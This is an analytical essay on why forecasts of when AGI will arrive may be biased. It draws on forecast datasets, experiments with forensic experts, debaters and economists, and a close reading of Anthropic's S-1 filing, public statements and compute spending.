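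Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is motivated forecasting, because a date that far off makes the forecaster's work look relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong before they retire. But people also like round numbers such as twenty, and taking midpoints could have added to the cluster by turning "ten to thirty years" into twenty. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence.

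The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions, rests on a misread spreadsheet column. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, showed this in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts, but a column labelled "expert authority" marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers the paper gives for experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that the column must have been misread.

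The column actually recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving other reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had justified their predictions differently on different occasions. Grace concluded that the paper was little evidence about whether experts and non-experts differ.

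Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with AGI researchers the most optimistic. However, Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are all consistent with four groups of just 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. With groups that small, there is about a one in six chance of seeing a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the first column by luck alone.

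Sarma and colleagues were still repeating the original finding in 2026, ten years after Grace's correction, and the paper's comparison of expert forecasts with past failures. The comparison with non-experts is unreliable because it depends on the misread column. The comparison with failures doesn't, but it is weaker than it sounds because it uses only 15 failed predictions, and those were bound to have fairly short dates. A prediction made in 1970 that AI was sixty years away, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

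### Why AGI researchers might give earlier dates

Even if the gap in Armstrong's table is real, it does not show bias, because we would see the same gap if nobody's stake had affected their forecast. Bias is still a plausible explanation. People who work on AGI gain the most if others think it is near, because their funding looks better spent and their careers look more important.

A selection effect would make timelines match strategies, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* similarly argues that people who think AGI is very far off are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. People who worry about AI's present harms but doubt that AGI is close often call themselves AI ethicists, and they probably wouldn't go to a "summit on existential security".

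AGI researchers may also know more. They work on the problem every day and could have seen signs of progress that others missed. If so, we should move our own dates towards theirs, but if the gap came from bias, we should discount their forecasts. We would expect early dates from AGI researchers under all three explanations, so we can't use those dates to tell which is right.

Nearly half of the futurists' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, a share much closer to that of AGI researchers than to that of other AI researchers. Better information is unlikely to explain the futurists' early dates, since they presumably knew less about the technology than people who worked in AI. Selection and motivated belief both remain possible explanations, because futurists also chose their profession and benefit from exciting predictions. This is weak evidence, since there may have been only 15 futurist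 predictions in total.

Following people as they change jobs would give better evidence. If selection is the cause, people who go into AGI research should already have forecast early dates as students, and their forecasts shouldn't change much once they are hired. If motivated belief is the cause, their forecasts should move earlier after they join and perhaps later again after they leave. If the cause is information they gain on the job, their forecasts should also change after they join, but they would keep what they had learned when they left, and their short-term forecasts should be more accurate than other people's. None of the surveys discussed here follows people in this way.

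### Group differences in later surveys

More recent surveys also find differences between groups, though the differences don't always match people's stakes. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers disagreed most with the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, averaging 1.86, compared with 2.93 for people in industry and 3.18 for academics. Selection and motivated belief would both lead to this result among people whose jobs exist because of AGI's dangers. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey.

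Respondents in industry gave an average rating of 2.29 to the statement that existing methods can lead to AGI, slightly below the academics' 2.40 and well below the safety researchers' 3.57. This is surprising, because they should have been especially confident if money made people bullish. Only about one respondent in six worked in industry, and many of them may have worked at companies with nothing to gain from AGI hype. Still, the result is some evidence against assuming that people with technology jobs always have short timelines.

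The gap between the heads of AI companies and everyone else is larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders have the largest stakes, but they also have the best view of unreleased systems, and they founded or joined these companies because they expected a lot from AI. So the same three explanations apply to them. Disagreement between the panel's experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and the experts' individual uncertainty accounted for the other half.

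Some apparent differences and similarities between groups' timelines come from the questions they were asked. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to professional forecasters', but they cite the AI Futures Project, whose dates are among the earliest, and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is a low bar. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms must choose targets narrow enough to check, which probably makes their dates earlier than those in expert surveys with broader definitions.

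The same people can also look more or less optimistic depending on whether a survey fixes the date or the probability. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public when an AI with subjective experience would exist. With the date fixed at 2034, the researchers' median probability was 25% and the public's was 30%, so the public seemed slightly more optimistic. With the probability fixed at 50%, both groups had a median of 2050. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answers to two questions differed by 69 years, far more than most groups differ from each other.

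People who run surveys sometimes misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) described 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the error.

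People can also easily misjudge the beliefs of a group they haven't asked. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the public's median guess was that AI researchers would give a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience by 2034, twice the real figure, and that researchers' median date would be 2035, fifteen years too early. The researchers made a similar mistake about the public, guessing 50% when the answer was 30%. A general impression that "AI people" all expect a breakthrough within a decade may be wrong in the same way.

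## How far taking a side moves an expert's judgement

Surveys can't show whether AGI researchers give early dates because they have a stake in the field, or chose the field because they already expected AGI soon. An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning people to sides at random. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI forecasters, but researchers have tried it with forensic psychologists, competitive debaters and students predicting prices.

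### Forensic experts

American prosecutors and defence lawyers often hire their own psychologists to say how dangerous an offender is. The allegiance effect is the shift in an expert's judgement towards the side that hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues measured it in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same group of sex offenders. Some of the experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

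The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the experts were deceived. They took two days of free training in two standard risk-assessment tools, then returned a few weeks later to score the files for $400. Before scoring, they spent only 15 minutes with a supposed lawyer for one side, who made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that four of the 108 experts guessed they were being deceived.

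One of the two tools was the Psychopathy Checklist, which is scored out of 40. On each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The largest effect on either tool was *d* = 0.85, where *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts.

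A court may hear one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pair. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the checklist. Ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. The effect was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement.

Some experts showed no bias, as Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But experts were bad at guessing which of their colleagues would be biased. According to Pacific Standard, public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older and younger experts suspected each other. Neither experience nor speciality predicted the bias.

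The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the money, the hope of more work, loyalty to a team or the one-sided briefing. Someone who forecasts for an AI company, or for a campaign against one, may be subject to all four.

Outside an experiment, experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. A further 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. On a scale of support for the death penalty from 1 to 9, those who would refuse only the prosecution averaged 2.0, compared with 3.3 for those who would work for any of the three.

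So some experts lean towards a side before anyone hires them, and in real trials this selection probably adds to the effect that Murrie's team measured. Selection can also skew the whole pool of experts. The psychologists who refused all death penalty work were more opposed to the death penalty than those who accepted some, so the experts available to a court support it more than their profession does. Researchers at AI companies may be a skewed group in the same way.

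### Weighing competing hypotheses

If experts are biased because they neglect the other side's evidence, making them consider it systematically might help. One way to do this is the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which Richards Heuer designed for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and crosses out items that fit all of them equally well. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

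Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested this on 159 people in Germany who knew how to assess witness credibility. They all read the same ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse. The researchers randomly told each person that their client was the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and about half then used Heuer's method.

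Heuer's method made no significant difference. Participants working for the defence still picked out more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. The gap was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only just statistically significant. Participants working for the defence chose slightly more one-sided evidence with the method than without it, though this could easily be chance.

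This was a weak test in one respect, because there was little bias to remove. The two sides' average ratings of how likely the allegation was to be true differed by only about 7 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments by Melanie Sauerland and colleagues, in which neither asking people to consider evidence for both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios removed the bias. An AI forecaster who has carefully listed the arguments on both sides may therefore still be biased.

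The participants working for the defence also found the case easier than those working for the court did, by 13 points out of 100. The defence's experts had heard only one side's view, while the court's had heard both. For the same reason, a forecaster whose colleagues all expect AGI soon may underestimate how hard the question is.

### The debating experiment

Self-persuasion means coming to believe a position because one has to argue for it. Debating tournaments are a good place to study it because the organisers assign sides at random. Everyone knows this, so debaters can't treat their assigned side as evidence of which side is right. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The debaters argued 19 motions on subjects such as geoengineering and breaking up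 technology companies.

Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then answered questions just before they spoke. The researchers measured three things:

- How likely the debaters thought it was that certain convenient facts were true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one question was whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
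- How likely they thought it was that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. This measures confidence in the case and leaves out confidence in one's own speaking.
- How they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion.

For the first two, the debaters could win money for accuracy under a scoring formula that rewarded honest answers. The table shows how far apart the two sides were.

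| Measure | Gap before the debate | In standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 | 7.9 points |
| Charity | 0.10 of a step, out of nine possible choices | 0.05 | 0.20 of a step |

Before the debate, the gap in donations was small enough to be chance, but the other two gaps were clear. Each gap is between two opposing sides, so it overstates how far either side moved. The online judges, who had no side to argue, gave answers about halfway between the two teams on the factual questions, so each side had shifted roughly 4 points from a neutral view.

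Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. The charity measure lowers this figure, which is about 28% for the two belief measures alone. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked topics that leave more room for self-persuasion, and that journals may have preferred striking results. When another team repeated one of the best-known laboratory experiments, the effect was about half the original size.

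An hour of debate didn't bring the two sides' views closer together. The gap on facts fell slightly, but not significantly. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of that gap, so it could have missed a smaller change. The gap in confidence rose less than the table suggests, because only the online debaters answered that question afterwards, and their gap started at 6.9 points. Most of the effect on facts was still there the next day.

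The debaters had been listening to each other, since they could think of 3.5 arguments for the other side on average after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. The gap between left-wing and right-wing debaters' views of the facts, which ran in the direction of their politics, also shrank from about 4.6 points to 1.4. Many of them had just argued against their own politics. Debaters seem to have learned from each other except where they had a side to defend, so a public debate between two AI forecasters may not do much to bring their predicted dates closer together.

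Offering more money for accuracy didn't clearly reduce bias either. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 left the bias about facts unchanged. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that could be chance. The researchers estimate that even with the larger prize, being biased cost a debater only about €2 in expected winnings, so we can't infer much about what would happen if mistakes were expensive.

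Experience reduced the gap on facts, which was 10 points for less experienced debaters and 4 for more experienced ones, but it made no difference to confidence. The judges at the online tournaments, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias quite well and, if anything, overestimated it. People in the debating world therefore know about self-persuasion but are still affected by it.

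### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants to. It doesn't require lying, or even ignoring evidence on purpose. It often happens when people search harder for arguments on one side and then forget to allow for that.

While preparing, the debaters on average thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the effect on the debaters' confidence but only 14% of the effect on their factual beliefs, so most of the effect on factual beliefs must have another cause.

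Self-persuasion may also help advocates convince others. Debaters whose beliefs before the tournament happened to suit their side got slightly better scores from the judges. The evidence is weak, but if sincere advocates are more convincing, the people who become well known for arguing about AI timelines are more likely to be sincere, whether or not they are right.

Researchers can also become attached to a theory without anyone hiring them or assigning them a side. Psychotherapists call this allegiance too. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) took 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses and compared those whose authors favoured the therapy, for example because they had invented it, with those whose authors didn't.

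Researchers usually report a therapy's benefit in a trial as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a good outcome with the therapy divided by the odds without it. This ratio was 1.31 times as large when the researchers favoured the therapy as when they did not (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If 30% of patients recover without therapy and neutral researchers find an odds ratio of 2, they would report that 46% recover with it. Researchers who favoured the therapy would report about 53%.

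Nobody assigned these researchers their allegiance, so the difference could have causes other than bias. For example, someone who invented a therapy may be better at delivering it. The ratio was higher, at 2.39, when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, which fits both bias and greater skill. Trials where somebody checked that the therapists were delivering the treatment properly showed no difference, but there were few such trials and the estimates are imprecise. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the neutral researchers found the larger benefit.

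Allegiance might also affect which method a researcher chooses. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that teams who favoured immigration found more positive effects than teams who opposed it, because the teams had designed their analyses differently. The same could happen with AI timelines, where the AI Futures Project's own methods gave dates more than a year apart for the same event. But *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a reply to the study, argues that the analysis was faulty and arguably showed no detectable bias, so the result is best treated as unsettled.

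### Forecasters with money at stake

The forensic experts and debaters were judging cases and arguments, whereas *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested how a financial stake affects a forecast when there is nobody to persuade. In the experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of what they were told were past wheat prices and predicted a future price. Some were randomly assigned to be "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and others to be "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy.

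The students playing farmers predicted higher prices than those playing bakers, although both groups saw the same charts and their predictions couldn't affect the price. Raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 didn't reduce the bias. The bias was larger for charts that the students found harder to predict, and among students who were more confident in their predictions.

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues similarly found that people were worse at recognizing visual patterns that could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money, especially when the image was ambiguous. Larger payments for accuracy reduced the bias only in tasks where trying harder could improve the answer. Someone forecasting AGI can try harder, but much of the uncertainty will remain.

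These results suggest that if campaigners who warn of an AI catastrophe dread AGI, wishful thinking should push their dates later, while having to argue for urgent action should push them earlier. For an investor who would profit from early AGI and also has to sell the idea to others, both pressures should push the date earlier. This suggests that the investor's early date deserves more suspicion than the campaigner's, although no experiment has compared the two.

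### Partisan economists

Economists who forecast growth for a living resemble AI forecasters more closely. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) linked the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting survey to their political parties. According to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?*, the study used campaign donations, voter registrations and employment histories, and covered forecasts from 1986 to 2023.

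When a Republican was president, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did, a difference equal to about 10% to 15% of average growth. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made similar forecasts, which helps rule out the possibility that Republican economists are simply more optimistic.

Republican economists were also less accurate under Republican presidents, which Kay and colleagues take as a sign that optimism made their forecasts worse. This is probably right, but there were only a few presidencies to compare. All four American recessions of those years (1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020) began under Republican presidents. Anyone optimistic at those times would have made inaccurate forecasts, even if their optimism had been reasonable.

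The economists seem to have been sincere. Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public discussion, most likely because they believe tax cuts do more for growth than other forecasters think. Party loyalty may not have distorted their forecasts, since a belief about taxes could have led someone both to join the Republicans and to forecast higher growth. If that belief was wrong, the forecasts would still be predictably wrong, and someone using them would need to correct for the error whether it came from the belief or from party loyalty.

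The evidence is mixed on whether skill with numbers or analytical reasoning protects people from this sort of bias. An early draft by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) cites an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people interpreted the same data, presented as results about either a skin cream or a gun ban. The most numerate people did best on the skin cream version but were the most polarized on the gun ban version. The draft also cites Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who found that people who reason more analytically are better at spotting fake news, even when it suits their politics.

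### Why noisy evidence makes prior views count for more

The two groups of economists disagreed about growth, but not about inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this with a model in which each forecaster combines noisy evidence with a prior view, which politics can influence. Growth is harder to predict than the other three, so forecasters rely more on their prior views when they forecast it.

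In a simple version of the model, the forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = *w* × prior view + (1 − *w*) × evidence, where *w* = *N* / (*N* + *U*)

Here *N* is the variance of the noise in the evidence, and *U* is the forecaster's prior uncertainty, also expressed as a variance. The noisier the evidence, the closer *w* is to 1. If two forecasters see the same evidence and have the same *N* and *U*, the gap between their forecasts is *w* times the gap between their prior views.

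Suppose one person's prior view is that AGI will arrive in 2032, another's is 2048, and the evidence points to 2036. If the evidence is noisy and both give their prior a weight *w* of 0.75, they will forecast 2033 and 2045, which are 12 years apart even if neither misreads the evidence. If the evidence is good and *w* is 0.25, they will forecast 2035 and 2039.

Evidence about AGI is surely noisier than evidence about next year's growth, so the model implies that prior views, including any that come from a stake, will influence AI timeline forecasts more. It also implies that two people can agree about how well AI will do on a test next spring and still disagree by decades about AGI. A forecaster's good record on short-term questions therefore gives only limited reassurance about their AGI date, because strong evidence may have outweighed the same prior view in the short-term forecasts.

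Other studies also find more bias where the evidence leaves more room for judgement. Murrie's experts were more biased on the more subjective tool, and Mayraz's students were more biased on the less predictable charts. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes research suggesting that expert witnesses in child abuse cases are more likely to favour their side when the evidence isn't blatantly flawed. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), which covers 12 American presidential elections, finds that households' expectations for the economy reverse sharply by party when the presidency changes hands, but their expectations for their own finances, which they know a lot about, don't. Nobody has any experience of AGI arriving, so forecasts of it leave a lot of room for judgement.

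But the model only explains why prior views matter, and doesn't show that they come from a stake in the outcome or that they are wrong. Someone who has studied how long past technologies took to spread also has a strong prior view, and would be right to rely on it when the evidence is poor.

Better evidence may also bring AI forecasters' dates together more slowly than the model predicts. Forecasts should converge as the evidence improves if everyone reads it in the same way. But the debaters heard the same arguments for an hour and stayed about as far apart as before, perhaps because each side weighed those arguments differently. AI forecasters may do the same with new evidence.

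### Applying these results to AI timelines

None of these studies concerns technology decades away, and their results can't be reliably converted into years. Suppose AI forecasters' median dates have a standard deviation of 12 years. The debaters' shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would then put the two sides three years apart, and the largest effect among the forensic experts would put them ten years apart. But the standard deviation depends heavily on a few extreme forecasts. Adding some forecasters who say 2150 would increase the calculated bias in years, even if nobody had become more biased.

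The effects also varied widely within a single study. The gap between opposing debaters' factual beliefs was 0.83 standard deviations for a motion about private military companies, but 0.28 in the opposite direction for one about seizing empty homes. Some of this variation is chance, since each motion had far fewer answers than the whole study, but Schwardmann and colleagues found more than chance would explain. The effect for a question about AGI could fall anywhere in that range, or outside it.

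Most of the people in these experiments had a side for an hour or two. People who argue about AI have usually done so for years, with colleagues who agree with them, and some have staked their careers on their position. This longer exposure could make the bias much larger. But AI forecasters also have time to notice their mistakes and critics who point them out, and several well-known forecasters have changed their predicted dates more than once in the past two years.

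The experiments had about as many people on each side, so their biases would largely cancel out in an average. The biases in AI timeline forecasts may not. If most of the people with the time and money to publish forecasts gain from predicting early dates, or most gain from predicting late ones, averaging their forecasts will not remove the bias.

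## Telling sincere bias from strategic statements

The debaters and students in those experiments mostly seem to have believed their biased answers. An AI forecaster might instead believe one date and announce another. One test is to compare what the same person says in two settings with different incentives. A sincerely biased forecaster will be biased in both, while a strategic one will change the answer to suit the audience.

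The reasoning can be written as a sum:

stated date = *E* + *b* + *s*

The date a forecaster gives in a particular setting can be written as *E* + *b* + *s*, where *E* is the date the evidence supports, *b* is the forecaster's sincere bias in years, and *s* is the strategic shift in that setting. Subtracting the date they give in one setting from the date they give in another cancels *E* and *b*, leaving only the difference between the two strategic shifts.

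Suppose the evidence points to 2035, and an executive tells interviewers 2029 but tells the board 2032. The three-year gap must be strategic. If the executive was frank with the board, the other three years, from 2032 to 2035, are sincere bias. But an outsider who doesn't know that the evidence points to 2035 can detect only the strategic part. If the executive also deliberately gave the board too early a date, the gap understates how much of the error is strategic.

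### Stock analysts

Stock analysts are good subjects for this test because they publish both a recommendation, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and an earnings forecast for the same company. Recommendations lean towards "buy", especially when the analyst's bank has recently helped the company sell shares. The analysts may be trying to please the company's managers and win more business for the bank. But they may also be sincere, since the bank might have taken on the company because the analyst liked it.

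In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007, revised 2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated sincere bias from strategic statements by looking at what analysts gain from each kind of advice. Small investors take recommendations at face value and large investors don't, so an inflated "buy" attracts small investors and does little harm to the analyst's reputation with large ones. An inflated earnings forecast is less useful to the analyst, because small investors tend to buy after a forecast update whether the news is good or bad, and large investors will think less of an analyst who gets earnings wrong. Managers also like a low forecast shortly before they announce results, because they can then beat it.

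A sincerely optimistic analyst should give both a high recommendation and a high forecast, while a strategic one should give a high recommendation but a lower forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar mainly compared recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same stock on the same day, and measured each against the consensus of analysts covering the company.

Among analysts whose banks had no recent tie to the company, those who gave more favorable recommendations also gave slightly more optimistic forecasts, though this could be chance. Among analysts whose banks did have a tie, those who gave more favorable recommendations gave significantly more pessimistic forecasts, which sincere optimism can't easily explain.

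The researchers then used the gap between the two kinds of advice to score each analyst, and found strategic distortion among more than half of them. That share is hard to interpret, because both measures are noisy and a recommendation will often look rosier than a forecast by chance. The persistence of the behaviour is better evidence. Analysts who had distorted advice about a stock distorted it at the next opportunity 62% of the time, compared with 49% for analysts who hadn't. When the researchers also counted old recommendations that analysts had left in place while issuing new forecasts, the figures were 75% and 34%. Some of this wider gap is probably automatic, since an unchanged recommendation will look much the same next time.

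Analysts who had distorted their advice before were equally likely to do it again whether or not their bank had ties to the company. If AI forecasters are similar, a forecaster's past behavior may be a better guide than their employer.

The test is also better at detecting strategy than at ruling it out. In an earlier draft, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) point out that recommendations and forecasts moving in opposite directions are clear evidence of strategy, but that we can conclude little when they move together. An analyst who likes a stock may be optimistic in both and still exaggerate in one. Similarly, an AI executive who gives early dates to every audience may still give slightly earlier ones to investors.

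Some analysts also seem to give better advice in private. In *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) couldn't listen to analysts' conversations with fund managers, so they looked at the managers' trades. They found cases where an analyst publicly recommended a stock while fund managers connected to that analyst were selling it.

The managers were more likely to vote for such analysts in "star analyst" competitions, apparently as thanks. Among the stocks the analysts recommended, those that the voting managers bought also did better than those they sold. This indirect evidence fits private tips better than it fits managers simply disagreeing with the analyst. Private tips also make an analyst's public recommendations a poor measure of the analyst's skill. Similarly, if an AI forecaster privately expects AGI in 2035 but announces 2029, we will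 learn little about how well they understand AI when the 2029 forecast fails.

### Governments before elections

A forecaster's incentives can also change over time. In *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Cipullo and Reslow (2022) studied growth forecasts by the US, UK and Swedish governments. They combined three comparisons: governments with other forecasters in the same period, months before an election with months after, and election years with other years. During campaigns, the governments overestimated growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, or up to 13% of average growth.

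The partisan economists described in the previous section seemed sincere. The governments' optimism looks more strategic because it was greatest when it would have been most useful. In the United States, it was larger when the president could run again and when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress. It was also generally larger when the election looked close. Which year's forecast was too optimistic also depended on the election date. It was the following year's in the United States, where elections come late in the year, and the election year's in Britain, where the elections in the sample came in spring.

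Cipullo and Reslow think the governments were probably trying to influence voters, but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. Ministers might become overconfident during a campaign and believe their own forecasts. Their bias would then be sincere, but it would still come and go with the incentive, so this test would misclassify it as strategic.

Having independent forecasters helped more in Sweden than in the UK. In Sweden, the Ministry of Finance's forecasts followed the election cycle but other public agencies' forecasts didn't, so voters could compare the ministry's forecasts with theirs. The UK handed official forecasting to a new Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010. Forecasts became more accurate overall, but the bias before elections remained.

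A reader could similarly check whether an AI executive's dates move earlier before a funding round or share sale and later after it. The comparison needs to include other forecasters, as Cipullo and Reslow's did, because if people with nothing to sell also moved their dates earlier at the same time, the likely explanation is that AI improved.

### Interviews and securities filings

An AI executive can give an early date in an interview at little risk. A company that sells shares to the public has to be more careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in its prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, can be compared with what its chief executive says elsewhere.

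In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports both Amodei's September warning, which gave a range of six to twelve months, and Anthropic's statement to investors in the filing that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The passage Ortutay quotes from the filing gives no date, and neither do the warnings Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

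This difference is weak evidence that Amodei exaggerated. He was saying how soon something could happen, whereas a list of risk factors covers what might hurt shareholders at any time. A date in a prospectus would also give disappointed shareholders something to sue over, so a company's lawyers have good reason to leave dates out, whatever its executives believe.

The same problem affects statements about how likely a catastrophe is. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in September an Anthropic employee put the odds of extinction above 10%. In the filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some people at the company share this concern. Someone could have written that warning whether they believed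 the risk was 1% or 25%.

A prospectus also creates its own incentives. A company can get into more legal trouble for leaving out a risk than for including an unlikely one, which encourages long lists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But the company also wants people to buy its shares, which is a reason to sound reassuring.

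Readers have disagreed about which of these incentives had more influence. Nolan calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the company, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. Both could be right, because Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares the filing with what Anthropic usually says. Mowshowitz's comparison is the relevant one here, and it suggests that Anthropic adjusts its tone for investors.

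The filing's account of the business is better evidence about timing. Mowshowitz describes the core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Nolan quotes a passage in which the company says its models "increasingly perform our research". A company that privately expected AI progress to stall would take a serious legal risk by telling investors this. So the filing is some evidence that Anthropic sincerely expects rapid progress, but it doesn't show whether the company privately expects AGI in 2027 or 2032.

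Anthropic has revised the filing several times, and submitted *Amendment No. 3* (2026) on 17 November. Comparing the versions would show whether its description of the risks changed as the sale approached.

### Policy submissions

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in a submission on AI policy that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It had given a similar date in public a month earlier, after the Paris summit. The match is little evidence that the forecast was sincere. An early date would help Anthropic's case for government attention and support in both settings, so a strategic speaker would have had no reason to change it.

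Comparing a company's submissions on different issues would be more useful. A company gains from forecasting an early date for AGI when it asks for faster data centre permits, but it might gain from forecasting a late one when it opposes a safety rule. If it said it expected AGI in two years in the first case and called AGI speculative in the second, it would be hard to believe both statements were sincere.

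### Spending, hiring and bets

Buying computing power costs much more than giving an interview, so spending can be a good guide to what a company believes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that by early November Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn as much as it has committed to spend, so it must expect its revenue to grow enormously, or at least be willing to bet on it.

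This makes it unlikely that Anthropic's talk of rapid progress is only marketing. But the company could expect huge demand for AI without expecting AGI by any particular year. The spending might also be a hedge. Suppose $100 billion of computing power would earn $1 trillion if AGI arrived before 2030 and nothing otherwise. A company that cares only about the average return should buy it if it thinks the probability of AGI by then is above 10%. An outsider who sees the purchase can infer that the company's probability is probably above 10%, but not that it is above 50%.

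Hiring is even harder to interpret. Ortutay reports that Anthropic lists failing to keep key staff as a risk to its business. This can fit with the company's expectation that AI will take over its research, because the people who know how to build an automated researcher may be most valuable just before they succeed. A stronger sign of an insincere forecast would be a company predicting AGI in two years while recruiting junior researchers for programmes that need ten years to produce results.

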